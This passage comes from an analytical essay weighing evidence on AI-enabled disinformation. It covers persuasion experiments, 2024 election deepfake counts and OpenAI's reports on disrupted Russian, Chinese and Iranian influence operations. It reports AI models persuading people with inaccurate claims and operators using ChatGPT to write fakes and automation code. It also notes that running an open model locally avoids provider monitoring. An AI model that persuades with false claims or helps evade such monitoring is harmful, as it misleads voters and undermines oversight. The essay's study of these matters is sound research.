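They attribute the remaining failures to "data voids", topics that reliable sources barely cover. Nearly all the citations of Pravda sites came in reply to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not reported. This is good evidence against the claim that the network has corrupted the models in general, but weaker evidence against chatbots as a channel for disinformation, because an operator can fill a void on purpose. Lawfare describes how a story that has spread through enough fringe websites ends up in chatbots' answers.

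Where that works, publishing articles is all the distribution an operator needs, and the cost of content matters again. But the articles reach only people who ask about the obscure topics they cover. The Pravda network mostly republishes material from Russian state media and officials, so it could have done most of this without generative AI.

### Persuasion per contact

The cost arithmetic leaves out how persuasive each contact is. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with almost 77,000 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model set up to change their minds.

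Talking to GPT-4o shifted opinions 41 per cent more than reading a 200-word message it had written. Personalising the arguments added less than one point. This is reassuring about tailored messages, but AI could still be used to persuade through conversations with large numbers of people.

To bring the small Llama model that Olejnik cites up to GPT-4o's level, the researchers had it write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the average shift from about 6 points to about 9.

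The second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, so the experiment doesn't show that a propagandist could get the same result with open weights alone. Someone with enough data on past conversations could presumably train an open model to do it. The small model had also matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and a newer version was more persuasive. In a later experiment, the August 2024 version shifted opinions by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8.

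Closed models have since persuaded people more effectively than skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. When the models had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, they no longer had an advantage over debaters who had trained against the AI.

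The advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims a model can fit into a conversation, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. This is a problem for the distribution-bottleneck argument, because cheap, fast content can itself increase the effect of each contact. But when the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

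The participants had also agreed to take part in paid surveys, and the median conversation in the attitude experiments lasted 14 minutes. Outside a study, few people accept an invitation to chat. Chen and colleagues showed a Meta advert offering $1 for a chat to 8,253 people, and 73 of them, less than 1 per cent, wrote at least two messages.

Chen and colleagues estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video adverts. But the comparison favours chatbots, because it assumes that adverts keep only 1 per cent of their experimental effect in real life and that conversations keep all of theirs. The 12 experts they surveyed gave a median estimate of 14 per cent for adverts, which would reduce the cost of adverts to about $7 per persuaded voter. On this evidence, a propagandist with money to spend would probably persuade more voters per dollar with adverts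 than with chatbots.

Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. The companies that run popular chatbots therefore already have an audience, but someone who downloads a model's weights still has to find one.

### The limits of demand

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) offer another argument for calm, one that doesn't depend on the cost of distribution. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, they argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume much more than supply does. There is already far more misinformation online than anyone reads. The average internet user sees very little of it, and a small, very active group accounts for most of the consumption. These are typically strong partisans and people with little trust in institutions. They seek out false stories that fit what they already believe, and they can find plenty without AI.

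Attention is also finite, so only so many posts can go viral, however many people write. Better-made fakes would face the same difficulty, since most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets. Because reliable content is so much more common, Simon and colleagues calculate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable news before it tipped the balance. The studies that detected no meaningful effect from Russian accounts in 2016 fit this picture. (Simon and colleagues also call the cost of reaching people a bottleneck, but they cite Kapoor and Narayanan there, so this is not independent support.)

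The demand-side argument, unlike the distribution-bottleneck argument, would still hold if accounts, agents and feeds all became free, because people would have no more time and much the same loyalties. It is therefore a good answer to the fear that the sheer volume of disinformation will change what most people believe.

Simon and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with competitive media, and that the effects could be larger elsewhere. They also set aside chatbots that befriend people and then feed them misinformation, which they considered entirely speculative in 2023. The persuasion experiments make that possibility harder to dismiss, though they provide little evidence of how often it would work.

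A more basic limitation is that influence operations often have aims other than converting strangers. Some try to mobilise people who already agree, so a small group of committed partisans is the right audience. Others try to make a fringe view look popular, which Feuerriegel and colleagues expect to become easier when many accounts can make the same point in different words. Schroeder and colleagues warn that agents could also harass journalists, politicians and dissidents until they withdraw from public life. Those messages need to reach only the person targeted, who has not sought them out.

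## What the 2024 elections and reported operations show

After the 2024 US presidential election, Kapoor and Narayanan checked their prediction against that year's elections around the world. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they reviewed every case in the WIRED AI Elections Project, a database of known uses of AI to make political content during those elections. They judged whether each case was meant to deceive and estimated what the deceptive ones would have cost to make without AI.

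### Seventy-eight cases

The analysis found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Campaigning was the most common of these uses, and in 19 of 22 campaign cases the apparent aim was to improve the candidate's materials rather than to mislead. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. The analysis also counted chatbots' wrong answers to election questions as non-deceptive. Four of the other 39 cases were financial scams, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception.

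For every deceptive case, they estimated that a Photoshop expert, video editor or voice actor could have made something similar for a few hundred dollars at most. The fake Biden robocall played a fixed recording, so an impersonator would have done almost as well. One video in the database featured a hired actor and used no AI.

Cheap fakes, which are deceptive media made without AI, were much more common than AI-generated content. The News Literacy Project, an American education group, found them seven times as often in the misinformation it documented about the US election. In Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to one. In a typical Indian example, someone cut the word "not" from a video of the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi predicting that Narendra Modi would not win.

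Other counts from 2024 were also low. In December, Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during the year's major elections. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes around the British general election, and 11 around the European and French elections.

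Kapoor and Narayanan were assessing their own argument, and the cost estimates are theirs. But the cases came from WIRED, and the other counts came from organisations that, apart from Meta, had no stake in the argument. Together, the cases and counts are good evidence that AI fakes were a small part of election misinformation in 2024.

### What replacement cost leaves out

A few hundred dollars is little to pay for one fake video, so the estimate shows that the fakes people noticed in 2024 didn't need AI. An operation built on volume might still need it, because a thousand videos at $300 each would cost $300,000, far more than the same number of AI-generated ones.

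Using an editor or actor to make a fake also creates witnesses and takes hours or days, which could be too long if the fake has to appear the night before a vote.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may have many gaps, but point out that the German Marshall Fund's list, which began in September 2023, has only 133 entries. This is some reassurance, but both lists cover only publicly known cases, so they will tend to miss the same things, such as fakes in private chats and text that no one recognises as machine-written. A count of incidents also gives little indication of how much material bulk publishers such as CopyCop produce.

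The study also did not compare open models with closed ones, so it provides evidence on whether AI made election disinformation worse, but hardly any on whether open release did.

### The Breakout Scale

Much of the evidence on covert operations since then comes from OpenAI, which has exposed 30 of them in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The company usually rates their impact on a scale from *The Breakout Scale* (Brookings Institution, 2020) by Ben Nimmo, now an OpenAI investigator.

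| Category | How far the operation spread | Example from OpenAI's reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | "Tech and Tariffs", China, June 2026 |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | Iranian accounts writing about the US election, August 2024 |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | "Fish Food", Russia, February 2026 |
| 4 | Mainstream media carried the content | "No Bell", Russia, February 2026 |
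| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people responded to it or repeated it | "Dark Clark", Russia, October 2026 |
| 6 | It led to a policy response or a call for violence | None |

The scale rates operations by where their content travelled, so a higher category does not always mean a bigger audience. "Fish Food" supplied posts to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers, and one of its tweets had over 150,000 views. Fish Food was rated at the high end of Category 3. "No Bell" ran Facebook Pages, the biggest of which had about 3,000 followers, but it was rated at the low end of Category 4 because it also placed articles on African news sites.

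*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the scale suits operations that try to go viral but works less well for others. Harassment is one example, since a campaign to frighten one dissident into silence can succeed in Category 1.

### Operations that reached almost nobody

OpenAI's first report on influence operations, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024), covered five campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. It found that OpenAI's services had not significantly increased the campaigns' audiences. None rated above Category 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. All five mixed AI content with other material. Nimmo, who investigates such operations for a living, told NPR in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped operators with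 volume and translation but did not solve their main problem, distribution. This is the bottleneck argument, though the evidence here is only five cases.

In August 2024, OpenAI banned Iranian accounts that had written about topics including the US presidential candidates, Gaza and the Olympics. Most of their posts drew few likes, shares or comments, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Disrupts Iranian Influence Operation That Used ChatGPT*.

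A Russian operation called Stop News counts slightly against the argument. OpenAI (2025) found that its main X account had 172 followers and had never received more than four retweets on a post. But its TikTok channel, which had about 1,900 followers and used an AI newsreader, had one video with 63,300 views. A recommendation feed can give an unknown account this kind of reach, as Kapoor and Narayanan conceded. However, views are cheap to buy, the least-viewed video had only 87, and OpenAI saw no sign that people reshared the YouTube videos or that the media cited them.

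The user linked to Chinese law enforcement recorded the results of "cyber special operations" in reports that OpenAI read. According to these reports, one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 posts, or 0.3 per cent, got over 300 shares or comments. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi did worse. OpenAI found YouTube videos from the campaign with no more than four views, and the user recorded that platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days.

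OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more Chinese campaigns. "Tech and Tariffs" used ChatGPT to make short comments and political cartoons attacking US technology policy, which fake accounts posted on X. Most got little or no response, so the campaign was rated Category 1. The other, "Data Center Bandwagon", blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Its operators also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms at once. The distribution-bottleneck argument rests on the assumption that AI does not provide this kind of help with distribution. However, OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the operators' own accounts.

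AI may still be useful to operators who fail to find an audience, because their employers often count posts and AI makes it easier to meet a quota. In a campaign defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, the instructions required every fake account to post 20 times a day. The operators of a Chinese campaign called "Sneer Review" generated both posts and the replies to them, then had ChatGPT write a performance review of their work, according to WGBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025).

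### Borrowed audiences

The best direct comparison of content with distribution comes from "Fish Food". One of its operators generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while the least-viewed, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. OpenAI concluded that engagement depended mainly on the accounts' popularity, not on the use of AI.

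This is close to a natural experiment, but a very small one. Follower counts do not fully explain the difference in views, since the bigger account had roughly 700 times as many followers but 2,600 times as many views. The tweets also differed in wording, so some may have been better.

The same user had ChatGPT translate a list of services that Rybar could sell to clients. The list included running X and Telegram accounts, a website for "investigative journalism", paid articles in French-language media and a network of amplifiers. Another proposal, apparently for election interference in Africa, added local agents and large events. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI gives no breakdown of the budget, but most of these items are distribution. This is better evidence that distribution accounts for most of the cost than anything in Kapoor and Narayanan's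 essays. However, the evidence comes from a sales pitch, and OpenAI could not find matching activity on the ground.

Other operators reached people by getting articles published in outlets that already had an audience. The operators behind "No Bell" wrote under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under his byline and no credible evidence that he exists. His photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg.

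Iran's "Bogus Bylines" operation did this on a larger scale. Its operators posed as seven invented journalists and pitched articles, mostly about the US-Iran war, to small and medium-sized outlets, which published nearly 100 of them. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and draft the emails to editors. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew little attention. OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2.

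Some of these placements were easier to get than they sound. One persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can sign up and post without prior review by staff. But the Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped make the writing authentic enough for legitimate outlets, and that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago.

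If Linvill is right, this case counts against the claim that generative AI does nothing for distribution. Better English gets more articles past editors and so gives them access to an audience. A comparison of production costs would miss this benefit.

Operators can also get respectable content without AI. The International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community promoted by Russian ChatGPT users, claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of the 36 articles checked on the institute's website were copied from elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category 3, and the Council on Foreign Relations also called its reach modest in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.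 The institute disputed the press coverage.

### "Dark Clark" and the forged email

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covered the Iranian journalists and a Russian operation in Latin America named "Dark Clark". OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5, the first time it had given that rating to an operation it had disrupted.

"Dark Clark" received the rating because of an email hoax. According to the operators' internal reports, they posed in May 2026 as the regional education authority in Lima and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera as a leader of the independence movement, but many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place, and the story reached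 the Polish press. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning people who profess support for Bandera from entering Poland.

The operators also ran a fake think tank, the Social Research Center, through an invented manager called Mia Clark. It recruited local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk reports that these employees seem to have produced much of its published material themselves. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and AI-generated campaign material was a minority of the work. They did use ChatGPT to write some fakes, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and a few of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

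OpenAI wrote that the Russian and Iranian operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". That seems fair for the Peruvian hoax, which anyone with decent Spanish could have written without AI. This supports the view that content was not the constraint, but sending the email also cost almost nothing. A believable sender, an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians, and luck were harder to come by, and none of them fits easily into a comparison of production and distribution budgets.

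There are also reasons to be cautious about the rating. The operators took credit for other events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI warned against trusting their claims of impact. And one more statement about Bandera from a politician who already held strong views about him is much less than a change in Polish opinion.

Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI sees a pattern across all 30 operations, in which those that place content in real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. The cases above fit this pattern. But measuring reach with the Breakout Scale partly builds in this result, because the scale defines Category 4 by media coverage.

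### Elections since 2024

The evidence for later elections is thinner and comes mostly from individual operations rather than counts of fakes. Some of the "Dark Clark" operation appeared designed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. The user in the Rybar operation asked about the electoral process in Burundi and Cameroon. OpenAI did not show an effect on a vote in either case.

The operations OpenAI described between June and October 2026 touched on American politics, but none seems to have focused on the November midterms. The two Chinese campaigns were about technology policy and electricity prices, and the Iranian one was mainly about the war. The reports all came out before election day, so they are weak evidence about the midterms.

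This does not overturn the picture from 2024, but it shifts attention from deepfakes, the main worry that year, to fake institutions and fake journalists that get their work into real outlets. The 2024 counts also reflect only the tools available then. AI video has since become very cheap, so those counts cannot rule out a larger share of AI fakes in 2026.

### What a closed-model company can see

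When an operation uses models from several companies, each company sees only what happens on its own. The user behind "No Bell" asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use with Google's Gemini, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that more and more of the malicious users OpenAI caught seemed to be using several models.

The reports are an even poorer guide to how widely operators use open models. Both Chinese campaigns of June 2026 criticized American AI but used it themselves, although capable Chinese open-weight models were available, and OpenAI could not say why. Perhaps ChatGPT was more convenient, as Musser guessed about an earlier network. But operators who preferred open weights would appear in OpenAI's records only if they made a mistake, so those records cannot show how common open models are.

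Social media companies can fill some of this gap, since they see the accounts and the audience whichever model wrote the posts. A lead from Meta started the investigation of "No Bell", and Meta banned the operation's Facebook Pages. According to KQED, Meta had reported in 2024 that operators' use of AI was not hampering its takedowns.

OpenAI has an interest in the findings too. Reports of disrupted operations advertise its monitoring, and reports of low impact suggest that its products do little harm. In GZERO Media's *Generative influence*, Josh Goldstein, lead author of the 2023 forecast about automated influence operations, cautioned against reading too much into the first report.

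Reach also doesn't measure effect, since a post with 150,000 views may change nobody's mind. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI disinformation measurably changed the 2024 US election result, but mainly because there was too little data on how such material affects voters.

The reports give some idea of how useful monitoring is. "Dark Clark" needed ChatGPT for little except office work, yet that work helped expose it. A locally run open model would have avoided that. Monitoring seems less effective in the Iranian case, where the known articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026. If the operators used ChatGPT for most of that time, monitoring took more than a year to stop them, and switching to open weights would have gained them little until then.
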